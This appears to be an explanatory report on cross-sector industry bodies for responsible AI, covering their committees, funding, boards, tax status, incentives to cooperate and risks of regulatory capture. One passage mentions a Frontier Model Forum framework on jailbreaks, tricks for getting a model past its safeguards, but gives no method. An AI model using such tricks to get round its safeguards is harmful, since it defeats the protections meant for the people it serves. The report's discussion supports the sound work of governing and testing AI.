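# Cross-sector industry bodies for responsible AI: their committees, their purposes and their effect on practice

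## What cross-sector AI bodies are and which kinds exist

A cross-sector AI body is an association, forum or consortium that works on how people build or use artificial intelligence and has members from several industries or kinds of organisation. Its members may include the companies that develop AI models, the banks and hospitals that buy them, universities, charities and public agencies. They meet because they share problems that one member can't settle alone, such as how to test a model before release, or whom to warn when someone finds a dangerous flaw in it. These bodies mostly produce written guidance and advice to governments. Some also build tests, fund research or run private channels for sharing warnings.

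These bodies have little power to compel anyone. Their members usually make voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law compels them to make. When an industry goes further and writes rules that it applies to its own members, the arrangement is called self-regulation. Assurance is checking by a party other than the developer that an AI system or a company meets stated requirements. In this report, adoption means a member's actual use of what the body recommends, as distinct from signing or endorsing it. Signing is easily mistaken for adoption because signatures are easy to count, while actual use is hard to observe.

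### The parts of a body

A board heads the organisation, carries legal responsibility for it, and approves its strategy and budget. A steering committee sets priorities for a programme of work and reviews its results. Sector committees and thematic working groups do the work under them. A sector committee is a standing group that covers one industry, such as health or banking, while a thematic working group addresses one problem, such as testing or transparency, across all industries. Many bodies also have an advisory board, usually made up of outsiders, which advises but has no vote.

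Few bodies use exactly these names. techUK, the trade association for Britain's technology industry, calls its steering committees "Councils". techUK (2026) describes 24 programmes, plus one for small firms, each with a staff team and a Council led by members. Working groups and forums report to the Councils. Some programmes cover a customer industry (health and social care, financial services, defence), and others cover a technology, such as AI and data analytics. The Frontier Model Forum, a group of large AI developers, has "workstreams". Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists four, all thematic: biology, cyber risks, the security of AI systems, and the frameworks developers use to manage severe risks.

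"Advisory" is the most ambiguous of the labels. Britain's new AI Assurance Consortium has an Industry Advisory Group whose members represent the companies that build, buy and deploy AI, whereas most bodies would look for advisers outside industry. Anyone assessing such a group needs to know who can vote and on what.

### Five kinds

A trade association is run by and for its member companies, and usually represents them to government. techUK has more than 1,100 members, over 700 of them small or medium-sized, and its *Become a member* also invites affiliates from outside the industry, such as law firms. Its own figures for 2025 suggest that much of its effort goes into dealing with government. It counted 24 industry reports, more than 100 responses to government consultations, 283 meetings with civil servants and 47 engagements with ministers. These figures don't show what effect the work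 had. Responsible AI is one of many strands of techUK's work, and its AI programme also aims to find markets for members and to spread the use of AI across the country, which is what techUK means by "adoption".

In a multistakeholder body, companies share seats with civil society groups, academics or others from outside industry. Most people in the field would name Partnership on AI, an American non-profit, as the example. Representatives of technology companies, civil society organisations and academic institutions founded it, according to its *Transparency and Governance*, and its bylaws still require as many board directors from non-profits as from companies. Its partners vary widely. One recent intake included a global law firm, a Spanish research foundation, a foundation that supports open-source software for libraries, a group working on how to share AI's economic gains, and MLCommons,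 itself a consortium.

The companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier developers, have their own body, the Frontier Model Forum. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), given to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, the Forum's director named its six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. For membership purposes, the Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms, on a range of performance benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities, all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The standard therefore rises as the technology improves. The Forum made the definition looser than "current state of the art" so that more companies could contribute.

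The Frontier Model Forum's six members are all technology companies, so on a strict reading it falls outside the definition given above. It belongs in the discussion because its mandate includes sharing safety information with government, academia and civil society, and because its members' decisions about their models affect every industry that uses them. The Forum is small, with operating revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year, and it mainly produces written documents. Its *Publications* list included 18 issue briefs and five technical reports by the end of July 2026. It also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million fund for outside research financed by companies and philanthropies, and its members have signed an agreement to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities.

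An open technical consortium produces tools that engineers can run. MLCommons describes itself as an AI engineering consortium in which companies and universities build measurement tools together. Its AILuminate suite contains benchmarks, or standard tests, for the risk and reliability of AI systems. It is easier to assess whether a benchmark has been useful than whether guidance has, because developers can publish their benchmark scores, while reading a best-practice paper may leave no record.

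Finally, a government agency can convene a consortium and set its agenda. The largest American example is the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, announced in November 2023. Work began in January 2024. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, widened its scope and called for new members to join the more than 280 organisations it had brought together. NIST wrote in its *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, that activity should "resume in earnest" in August, which implies a lull beforehand.

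It is debatable how much of the consortium's original purpose survives. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* interprets the change as part of the Trump administration's move away from "safety", a year after the parent institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST describes it as an expansion of the consortium's goals, with an emphasis on measurement, innovation and adoption. The six task groups partly support both readings. One drafts standards for testing, one builds a toolkit for assessing AI's risks and impacts, one looks for gaps in evaluation science, and one writes templates for documenting models and data. Another works with an intelligence research agency on the weaknesses of language models, including leaks of sensitive information, and NIST has restarted the old group on chemical and biological security. Safety work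 therefore continues, although the consortium's name no longer mentions it. It is harder to tell what the consortium achieved in its first two years because, as FedScoop reports, NIST has not shared records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments.

Its membership is the most clearly cross-sector of the five. NIST's published list includes Anthropic, Amazon, Apple, Boeing, the Bank Policy Institute, Baylor College of Medicine and a seed company, Beck's Superior Hybrids. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* adds state and local governments. Only organisations can join. Each signs a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract for joint work with a federal laboratory, and must name in it every employee who takes part, however informally. The agreement also requires members to use only a set paragraph when they describe the consortium in public.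 That paragraph states that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse any, so a company can't properly present its membership as a mark of approval.

| Kind and example | Who belongs | Who pays | What it produces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trade association: techUK | Over 1,100 technology firms, mostly small, and some affiliates | Members, through membership and sponsorship | Policy positions, consultation responses, reports, events |
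| Multistakeholder non-profit: Partnership on AI | Companies, civil society groups, academic institutions | Philanthropies and companies, through charitable contributions | Research and recommendations |
| Forum of frontier developers: Frontier Model Forum | Six large AI developers | Member firms, through fees | Issue briefs, technical reports, research grants, an information-sharing channel |
| Open technical consortium: MLCommons | Companies and universities | Participants contribute engineering work | Benchmarks, including AILuminate |
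| Consortium convened by government: NIST AI Consortium | More than 280 organisations from many industries, non-profits and public bodies | Participants contribute expertise, products, data or models | Draft standards, evaluation methods, documentation templates |

The rows of the table overlap because these bodies join one another. MLCommons is a partner of Partnership on AI. The Frontier Model Forum was a founding member of the government consortium, which also includes a software trade association. In June 2026 techUK assembled a coalition of only trade associations, from pharmaceuticals, energy, manufacturing, accountancy and other fields, to promote what techUK's *UK industries unite to accelerate AI adoption* (2026) calls meaningful and responsible uptake of AI. One large company can therefore be represented in several bodies at once, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a broad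 consensus than it seems.

### Two American legal forms

Non-profits in the United States take their legal character largely from the tax code, and two of its categories recur among AI bodies.

Section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code covers charities, including organisations with educational or scientific purposes. Charities pay no federal income tax on income from their charitable work, and donors can deduct their gifts. In exchange, a charity must serve the public rather than private interests. It may not support or oppose candidates for office, and lobbying (trying to influence legislation) may not be a substantial part of its work. Since "substantial" has no fixed meaning, a charity can choose a different test, which limits its lobbying spending on a sliding scale, up to a maximum of $1 million a year.

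Section 501(c)(6) covers business leagues, including chambers of commerce and most trade associations. A league exists to improve conditions for a whole line of business rather than to perform particular services for individual members. It too is exempt from income tax, but it may lobby without limit on matters that concern its members' trade, and it may take part in election campaigns if this is not its main activity. Payments to a league do not count as charitable gifts, but companies can normally deduct their dues as a business expense, except for the share spent on lobbying.

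Partnership on AI is a 501(c)(3), so a statute limits its lobbying. The Frontier Model Forum is a 501(c)(6), the same form as an ordinary industry lobby. It has its own policy against lobbying, but it could drop that policy without changing its legal form.

The Forum abstains from lobbying but still comments on policy. It sent the government a submission on the AI Action Plan in March 2025 and has commented on several NIST documents. Meserole told the House subcommittee that he would refrain from advocating specific policy measures, then recommended that policymakers strengthen existing information-sharing channels rather than build new ones, and that they clarify what antitrust law allows companies to share. These recommendations are mild, and arguably the kind of expert advice a legislature wants from such a witness, but they are still policy advice from an organisation funded by six companies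 with a stake in that policy.

Neither legal form determines who controls a body. The tax code limits a body's purposes and spending, but the Partnership's bylaws set the balance of companies and non-profits on its board. British bodies such as techUK fall outside both categories.

### What these bodies are not

A company's own AI ethics committee may discuss the same questions as a cross-sector body, but it answers to one company and can stop a product if management lets it, which a cross-sector body can't do to any member. The same people often work in both settings. For example, Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, holds the company's seat on the Forum's board. This overlap gives the body a way to influence the company's decisions, but it also means that the people who write the shared guidance have their own employer's practice to defend.

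A government advisory committee advises officials. In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires such a committee to have a charter, a balanced membership and meetings open to the public. Industry bodies have no such duties. Governments also set up bodies that resemble industry bodies because they have committees, but are part of government. For example, Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) reports that a new federal task force on AI used its first meeting, in October 2026, to set up protocols, a risk study and various committees.

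Formal standards organisations, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), are the easiest to confuse with AI consortia, because both publish documents about good practice. A formal standard goes through set stages of drafting, comment and voting, and at ISO the voters are national standards bodies. A consortium can publish whatever its members agree to, which is quicker, but the result carries less authority. Some consortium work also feeds into formal standards. One of the NIST consortium's task groups writes "zero drafts", preliminary standards that are as thorough as the participants can make them, which then enter the standards process led by the private sector. The Frontier Model Forum sent NIST comments on the outline of a draft standard for testing AI systems, so a few companies' views can pass through two bodies before a standards committee votes.

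### A short chronology

Partnership on AI began in 2016, with early multi-year grants from Apple, Amazon, Meta, IBM, Microsoft, and Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. Business lobbies followed. On 26 July 2019 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2019), the country's main general business association, announced a working group to educate lawmakers and the public about AI while "advocating for policies that enable it to flourish". The Chamber described a diverse set of industries, but the four people it named to lead the group came from a consultancy (Accenture) and three technology companies (Splunk, Clarifai and IBM).

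Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI introduced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined it in May 2024. NIST announced its consortium in November 2023.

The UK's AI Assurance Consortium, launched in June 2026, doesn't fit neatly into any of the five kinds. BCS, the professional body for computing, chairs it, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology supports it, and techUK leads the industry group. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), the consortium is to spend its first year writing a voluntary code of ethics for assurance practitioners, the people who check AI systems, along with a framework of the skills they need, and mapping the data and information they require from clients. A professional certification scheme may follow, probably starting with AI auditors. techUK puts the existing workforce at over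 12,000 people, who have no agreed competency framework and no professional body to set standards for them.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a self-regulator, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027, Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

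## Deciding what the body is for

Founders have to decide what an industry body is for before they can sensibly choose its members, funding or committees. A body that polices its members, as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have to, needs inspectors and the power to expel members, which a body that briefs ministers does not need. Most founders choose some mixture of six purposes.

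| Purpose | What it produces | Powers and staff it needs | What would show that it worked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speaking to government | Consultation responses, briefings, testimony | Authority to speak for members; policy staff | A law or policy that changed in the way the body asked |
| Writing shared guidance | Best-practice papers, frameworks, templates | Time from members' own specialists; an editor who can settle disputes | Members rewrote their internal procedures to match |
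| Exchanging information | Warnings, incident reports, meetings of peers | Confidentiality terms, a secure channel, competition lawyers | One member fixed a flaw because another reported it |
| Building shared tests | Benchmarks, test data, software | Engineers, computing power, control over who sees the questions | A developer changed a release, or a buyer chose differently, because of a score |
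| Funding research | Grants and published studies | Money; reviewers who don't answer to the donors | Findings that other people use, including some the donors dislike |
| Certifying or policing members | Certificates, audit reports, sanctions | Power to inspect, refuse and expel; auditors; an appeals process | Members behave better than similar outsiders, and some applicants fail |

A committee can spend all its time on advocacy to government. The terms of reference in techUK's *AI and Data Analytics Leadership Committee* say that the committee represents the British AI and data industries, leads techUK's policy responses, and picks priorities that will increase the use of AI. They do not list setting or checking safety practice among its duties. It is also hard to show that advocacy worked, because a ministry may have intended the change anyway. Softening a law as members wanted may leave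 the public worse off, so a good record in advocacy is not evidence of a good record on safety.

Shared guidance depends on the people who do the work inside member companies. The Frontier Model Forum recently published a framework on jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model past its safeguards. Outsiders can comment until 21 December 2026, and the Forum will then revise the text in consultation with its members. Many comments would show interest in the framework, but a change in how a member decides whether to release a model would be much better evidence that it affects practice.

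Companies can exchange information through something as modest as a discussion group. BSR, a membership organisation for sustainable business, runs groups in which companies work through common problems, including one for AI developers on labour rights in the supply chain for AI data. Some of these groups cost extra on top of membership, so whether companies keep paying is a rough test of their value. The Frontier Model Forum's members have agreed to exchange private warnings about security flaws, which need much more legal and technical protection than group discussions do.

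The difficulty with research funding is who chooses the projects. The AI Safety Fund was first run by an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. The fund has made two rounds of grants and will spend what remains on narrow projects. Companies whose models the researchers study now sit on the board of the organisation that manages the grants, although this arrangement may work well.

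Certification is the most demanding purpose a body can take on. Barnett and King explain in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) that a certificate is informative to outsiders only if joining is worthwhile for good performers and too burdensome for poor ones. Someone credible, usually an outside auditor, must check compliance, and customers or campaigners must be able to reward or punish individual firms. Policing members also discourages them from sharing information, because a company that reports its own near miss to a body that can expel it is supplying evidence against itself.

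### Why rivals cooperate

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and insurers and the public came to distrust other chemical companies too. In a 2002 book chapter, Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett called this interdependence a "reputation commons". When outsiders can't tell a careful firm from a careless one, each firm's conduct affects the reputation of all the others, much as each boat's catch affects a shared fishery. After the Three Mile Island accident, the founding chairman of the American nuclear industry's safety institute said that each plant's licensee was "a hostage of each other licensee".

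Barnett and King tested the idea on share prices. They measured how the shares of other chemical firms moved in the days after 92 accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost the other firms about 0.3% of their value. After Bhopal, the figure rose to 1.1%. Once the industry had set up Responsible Care, its self-regulation programme, the loss became negligible.

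Earlier studies had found that members of Responsible Care cut their pollution no faster than non-members, which is a reason to doubt that the plants had become safer. Barnett and King suspect that communication repaired the industry's reputation, through plant tours, contact with local officials and quick explanations after an accident. They did not measure the communication, so this is a hypothesis. If they are right, a body can repair an industry's reputation without changing what its members do, so founders who care about conduct can't take a better reputation as proof that it has improved.

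It is uncertain whether AI companies share a reputation to the same degree. The large developers have well-known brands, which should help the public tell them apart. But customers have few ways to judge how safe a model is, as Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019).

Companies also cooperate to head off regulation. In *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, Lenox (2003) calls the threat of future law the most obvious pressure on an industry to regulate itself, and the chemical association gave it as one reason for starting Responsible Care. A scheme that began as a way to avoid legislation may become a serious one, though a critic may take the original motive as proof of bad faith. In *Green Clubs*, a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes, Potoski and Prakash (2013) accept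 that some programmes are mere show, but they care less about the founders' motives than about whether firms change their behaviour.

A simpler motive is to share costs, since companies that all need the same test can pay for it together. Askell and colleagues suggest joint work on safety datasets, benchmarks and defences against synthetic media, as long as it complies with antitrust law, which forbids competitors from colluding at their customers' expense.

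Customer demand is less consistent. One experiment that Potoski and Prakash review found that women were more likely to buy clothes if told that the maker belonged to a programme to reduce water pollution, but the information had no effect on men or on shoppers in outlet stores. Business customers look more promising. Where many firms in importing countries had adopted ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, exporters abroad tended to adopt it too. A hospital or bank that buys AI can likewise write a requirement into a contract, which is one argument for including buyers as well as developers in the body.

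### Why each firm would rather the others paid

Suppose six firms can each adopt a safeguard. It costs the adopter 10 and is worth 3 to every firm, including the adopter, because it reduces the chance of a scandal that would hurt them all. Each firm's gain depends on how many of the other five adopt it.

| Other firms that adopt | Gain if this firm adopts | Gain if it does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
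| 0 | −7 | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 5 | 12 |
| 5 | 8 | 15 |

If all six firms adopt, each receives 18, pays 10 and gains 8. A firm that drops out while the other five adopt receives 15 and pays nothing. However many others adopt, adopting leaves a firm 7 worse off, because it spends 10 and gets back only 3. Yet if all six reason this way, none adopts and each gains nothing instead of 8. Economists call it free-riding when a firm takes the benefit and leaves the cost to others. To stop it here, the body must either give adopters a benefit worth more than 7 that other firms can't get, or penalize firms that don't adopt by more than 7.

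However, as Lenox points out, a firm can escape a voluntary programme's punishment by leaving. A penalty therefore can't hurt a firm more than losing its membership would, and a body that gives its members nothing of value can't penalise them at all.

Partial cooperation can survive without any such benefit or penalty. Four adopters gain 2 each, but three would lose 1 each. Each of the four therefore stays if it believes that its departure would end the scheme and leave it with nothing. The scheme can survive even though the other two firms gain 12 each without adopting. Lenox reports something similar in the chemical industry, where a critical number of firms kept Responsible Care going although each would have gained by free-riding.

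Repetition also helps. Suppose the firms choose every year, and the others stop adopting for good once anyone drops out. Dropping out then earns 15 once and nothing afterwards, while staying in earns 8 every year. If *d* is the value a firm puts today on a gain of 1 next year, staying in is better when 8/(1 − *d*) is greater than 15, which means *d* must be above 7/15, or about 0.47. Most companies are more patient than that. But the threat works only if the others can see who has dropped out and the future resembles the present. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress in AI could make development more like a single round.

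They also explain why AI companies might be especially tempted. If being first brings a large reward, a company can improve its chances by spending less on safety, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same. The argument assumes that being first is a real advantage, and they acknowledge that it may not be. They argue that drug companies, which also gain from speed, don't race each other to cut safety because regulation, liability and the market already make them bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

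Askell and colleagues identify five things that make a company more likely to cooperate: it trusts the others to cooperate, it would gain more if all cooperated, it would lose little by cooperating alone, it would gain little by defecting while the others cooperated, and everyone would be badly hurt if nobody cooperated. With two players, the rule is to cooperate when *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*, where *p* is the chance that the other player cooperates. The payoffs are *a* when both cooperate, *b* for cooperating alone, *c* for defecting on a cooperator and *d* when both defect (a different *d* from the one above).

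In the six-firm example, if the other five act as a bloc, the payoffs are 8, −7, 15 and 0. Adopting is then worth 15*p* − 7 and not adopting is worth 15*p*, so not adopting is worth 7 more however much the firm trusts the others. Meetings that build goodwill will not persuade a purely self-interested firm to adopt in a single round, so the body has to change the payoffs.

Trust matters much more when one bad performer can ruin things for everybody. *Weak Links and the Management of Reputational Interdependencies*, which examines European chlorine producers, argues that industry reputations increasingly work like this. If the example is changed so that each firm receives 18 when all six adopt, and nothing when even one holds out, a firm no longer profits by dropping out. It will adopt if it thinks there is more than a 10/18 chance, or about 56%, that all the others will too. If it judges the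 other five independently, it must be about 89% sure of each. The body may then need only to let members see what the others have done, so inspection or disclosure would be a better purpose than handing out rewards.

Where the body does need to reward its members, the usual option is to let them use its good name. Potoski and Prakash treat voluntary programmes as clubs. Members' main obligation is to meet the club's standards, and in return only they may use its name. Stricter standards make the name more valuable but attract fewer members. If everyone has joined, membership does little to identify the leaders.

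Responsible Care seems to have fallen short as a club in this sense. Barnett and King found that accidents at member firms did less damage to the rest of the industry, but that members were no better protected than non-members from accidents at other firms. In the example, the programme added to the 3 that every firm receives but contributed little to the 7. A programme that doesn't check its members can also attract the wrong firms. Lenox found that dirtier companies tended to join Responsible Care, perhaps to deflect scrutiny. Other clubs have done better. Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* analysed about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government regulations.

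Governments can also provide the reward, sometimes without announcing it. The US Environmental Protection Agency promised no favours to companies that joined its voluntary 33/50 programme, but one study in Potoski and Prakash's review found that inspection rates fell by 6.6% for participants and rose by 8% for other firms.

### Lobbying and safety work under one roof

The Frontier Model Forum states that it "does not engage in lobbying". techUK and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce make no such promise, since speaking for industry is a large part of what their members pay for. How much the Forum's statement rules out depends on how lobbying is defined. Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard, says in Confino's *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members...* (2023) that any attempt to influence policymaking can count as lobbying. By that standard, the Forum's testimony to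 Congress and its comments on official documents qualify. American tax law uses a narrower definition that does not cover comments on a technical standard.

The Business Roundtable, a lobbying group of chief executives, has openly combined the two roles. *CEOs of America's biggest companies detail how to achieve 'responsible A.I.'* (Kahn, 2022) describes two documents that 61 chief executives from 18 industries helped to write. One sets out ten principles for companies, such as reducing unfair bias and making systems as explainable as possible. The other sets out ten for government, including that regulation should be specific to each industry and that officials should adapt existing rules before writing new ones. The first document strengthens the case for limited regulation made in the second, because legislators have less reason to act when companies promise to behave well.

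Lenox gives an institutional reason for keeping the roles apart. Many trade associations mainly lobby to minimise their members' regulatory costs, and they depend on those members' voluntary support, so they are badly placed to discipline them. Lobbying also makes a body's guidance less credible, because outsiders who know that the body opposes new laws will wonder whether its guidance describes good practice or just the most that its members would accept to avoid a law.

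A respectable counterargument is that an association already speaking for an industry has services it can withhold from companies that do not take part. From 1990 the American Chemistry Council made Responsible Care a condition of membership, so a company that wanted to leave the safety programme had to give up the association's other services too. Early briefings and a say in the industry's position can therefore help make up the 7 in the example.

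A body that never asks for a law also gives up the remedy that would bind non-members. Askell and colleagues cite Microsoft, which called for regulation of facial recognition partly because a company might not recover the cost of developing safeguards voluntarily. Officials also need technical knowledge that only companies have. Fagan thinks regulators will always be behind, and he holds policymakers responsible for preventing undue influence. That seems too generous to the companies, which decide much of what policymakers hear.

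The case for separating the body from lobbying is strongest when it certifies or polices its members, because a lenient verdict would then directly help the lobbyists. The case is weaker when the body only publishes voluntary guidance. Even a strictly separate safety body can still talk to government. It can publish every submission it makes, keep to technical matters its members know first-hand, and give lobbyists no part in approving its guidance.

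### The charge of protecting incumbents

When the largest AI developers began making joint commitments in 2023, critics complained that self-regulation could create new technology monopolies (AIwire, 2023). The theory behind the complaint goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that established firms may welcome strict rules because the rules keep newcomers out. For example, a safeguard that costs 10 takes 1% of the revenue of a company that earns 1,000, but half the revenue of one that earns 20. Large companies therefore raise their smaller rivals' costs if they write guidance that a legislature or a major customer then makes compulsory.

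Membership rules can add to the suspicion. The Frontier Model Forum requires applicants to show that they have the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. A start-up can comment on a draft but can't help decide what goes into it. But big companies may take the lead for an innocent reason. Potoski and Prakash note that large firms often start such programmes because they have the most to lose from a rival's misconduct, while small firms worry about the cost of complying. The founders' size therefore does little to confirm or dispel the suspicion.

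The opposite danger may be greater. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts about regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes public policy to serve its own interests at the public's expense. Most of the experts feared that industry would secure weak rules or none. Their examples included efforts to raise the computing threshold in the European Union's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. Most did not think that American policy had already been captured, but they were interviewed in early 2024, and the situation may have changed since. Wei and colleagues also doubt the sincerity of some accusations of capture, particularly those from companies that stand to benefit.

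The experts mentioned agenda-setting, which means shaping which problems get attention, in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other channel of influence. A cross-sector AI body sets the agenda whenever it chooses its topics, even if it never meets a legislator. The Frontier Model Forum's focus on severe risks is defensible, but it leaves others to raise unfair lending decisions and lost jobs.

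Anyone who suspects that a body's guidance creates barriers to entry should work out how much it would cost a company with twenty engineers to follow it, and whether the body's members want it to become law. Someone who suspects instead that the rules are weak should compare the recommendations with what the members were already doing when they wrote them.

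## Choosing who pays, who votes and who advises

The founders of a cross-sector AI body decide early who will pay for it, who will vote and whose advice it will take. These choices are hard to undo because the people who would lose their vote can usually vote against the change. Google and Microsoft helped to found both Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum, yet the two organisations are set up in almost opposite ways.

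### Equal seats at Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI began with six directors from non-profits and six from its founding companies. Apple, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft each had a seat, and Google and DeepMind took turns in the sixth. The board has since grown, but the rule of equal numbers remains. Its roster from before some changes in 2025 lists 18 directors, nine of them from companies (Amazon, Apple, Capital One, DeepMind, IBM, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). The numbers are equal only if the BBC, a public broadcaster that uses AI itself, is not counted as a company.

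Those nine represented different interests. Three worked at universities and two in philanthropy, and the rest came from the BBC, the Brookings Institution, a disarmament centre in Vienna and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Only the ACLU is mainly a campaigning organisation. Some non-company directors also come from organisations that fund the Partnership. Its founding vice-chair was Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation, which gave the Partnership $800,000 in 2020. A foundation may guard the public interest better than a company, but it has its own programme to advance, and giving it a seat is not the same as giving one to the people whom AI systems affect.

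The partner organisations do not seem to elect the board. American non-profits whose members elect directors must explain how on their tax return, and Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), which covers 2024, contains no such explanation. Founding companies have tended to keep their seats. When directors from DeepMind and IBM finished their terms in 2025, Partnership on AI announced successors from Google DeepMind and IBM. IBM put forward Roslyn Docktor, who runs its public policy agenda, to succeed Francesca Rossi, its global leader for responsible AI. The third new director was Christina Colclough, an advocate for workers, who joined as William Covington of the University of Washington's law school left.

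For years, the chair also came from a founding company. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft held the post until October 2023, when Jerremy Holland of Apple took over. Jatin Aythora of the BBC has since replaced Holland.

Giving companies and other members equal numbers of board seats does not guarantee them equal power. Suppose a board has nine company directors and nine others, and a motion passes by a simple majority of ten votes. All the company directors want a weaker text, and each of the other directors has a 10% chance of siding with them, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%, so the companies will usually win. If a motion instead needs a majority within each group, five of the nine other directors must agree, and the companies' chance of winning falls below one in a thousand.

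A board split equally between companies and outsiders favours whichever side is more united. Directors don't always vote in blocs, and competing companies may well split, but the companies are more alike than a law school, a foundation and a civil liberties group. Founders who want outsiders to have a real check should therefore set the voting threshold as carefully as the number of seats. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, divides its members into economic, social and environmental chambers with a third of the votes each.

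As another safeguard, the Partnership's directors approve the overall research and strategic framework but do not decide the substance or outcome of individual projects. A director from Amazon or the ACLU therefore can't change a finding about, for example, automated management of warehouse workers. Instead, the staff and the partners who work on the project influence the text. Staff salaries and executive pay made up $5.3 million of the $8.4 million the Partnership spent in 2024.

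This rule protects a project once it exists, but the board still approves the framework that determines which projects begin. When VentureBeat (2020) asked Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, about AI's role in concentrating power among technology companies in an October 2020 interview, she said the Partnership had produced no research and formed no steering committee on the question. It did have an initiative on sharing prosperity more widely. There may have been good reasons for the gap, such as a small staff and a crowded agenda. Still, anyone judging whether donors influence a body should look at the subjects it has never taken up as well as its finished reports.

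### Gifts without instructions

Each company that joins the Partnership makes an annual charitable contribution. Legally, this is an unearmarked gift, so the company gets no goods or services in return and can't direct the money to a particular project. The rules give foundations a more direct way to shape a piece of work. Partnership on AI's *Our Funding* describes specific project funds, under which a funder and the Partnership agree on a project with explicit outputs. According to Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026), companies provided 53% of revenue and philanthropy 47%.

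The gift rule stops a company from buying a project, but the company can still decline to give again. How much the threat of withdrawal matters depends on the size of the gift and how long the organisation could manage without it.

The Partnership does not publish its membership fees. *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*, a newsletter summary of reporting by Wired, gives the magazine's estimate that for-profit members paid a few hundred thousand dollars. Baidu, the Chinese search company, joined in 2018 as the only Chinese member and left in 2020, blaming the high cost of membership and its own financial difficulties. A fee of $300,000 would have been about one fifty-thousandth of its 2019 revenue of $15.4 billion. Experts suspected that tension between the United States and China was the real reason it left, which seems more plausible than the cost.

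A gift of $300,000 would have been about 3% of the Partnership's $9 million revenue in 2024, so the Partnership could survive the loss of one such donor fairly easily. Losing several at once would be much more serious, and it could happen because companies in the same industry may well object to the same report.

Its reserves offered more protection in the early years than they do now. The filings in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* show net assets of $13.9 million at the end of 2018, enough for nearly two years of spending at the 2019 rate. The Partnership then spent more than it received in each of the next five years, by a total of $7.3 million. A surplus in 2024 brought net assets back up to $7.2 million, or about ten months of that year's spending, though some of those assets may not be free to spend. Large reserves matter to an organisation that wants to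 publish things its donors dislike, because they give it time to replace a donor who leaves.

Disclosing funding alongside a study also helps readers judge it with possible conflicts in mind. In its *Funding Disclosure* for one study, Partnership on AI stated that it had paid all the costs itself, including those of two online meetings, and that Apple was a founding partner and donor. A general list of funders on a website is less useful, since few readers of a report will look it up.

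### One company, one director at the Frontier Model Forum

It is much clearer who is in charge of the Frontier Model Forum. Its member companies pay its fees, and its board consists of their representatives. In its first tax return, which covers July 2023 to June 2024 and is republished on the non-profit filings website Siviq, the Forum reported a single class of voting members, each of which appoints one director. It reported five voting directors, who appear to have been executive director Chris Meserole and one person from each of the four founding companies. Natasha Crampton, who holds Microsoft's seat, is also one of the 18 members of the Partnership's board.

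The Forum received $2 million in dues that year. It did not report how much each member paid, but a flat fee of $500,000 would fit the figures. At that rate, the four founders would have paid $2 million in total. Six members would have paid $3 million, which matches the operating revenue the Forum reported for the following year, after Amazon and Meta had joined. The Forum was also still owed exactly $500,000 in June 2024, the amount of one such fee. This is a guess from round numbers, and other arrangements could produce the same totals.

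An equal fee makes equal votes easier to defend. If members pay different amounts, the largest payer may expect more influence, and the others may resent paying for its priorities. But $500,000 is trivial for Google and substantial for a small developer, so a body that hopes to admit smaller companies might do better to scale its fees to revenue and still give each member one vote.

Money alone does not buy a seat. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page sets out three criteria for new members.

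The capability criterion keeps out small start-ups, but it also excludes most of the hospitals, banks and manufacturers that use frontier models, however much they know about how the models fail.

To meet the safety criterion, an applicant must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and must publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must also show that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their life, using processes that could delay or suspend a release, and that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society.

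Finally, a member must take part in the Forum's workshops and activities and promise to help fund its safety work for at least three years.

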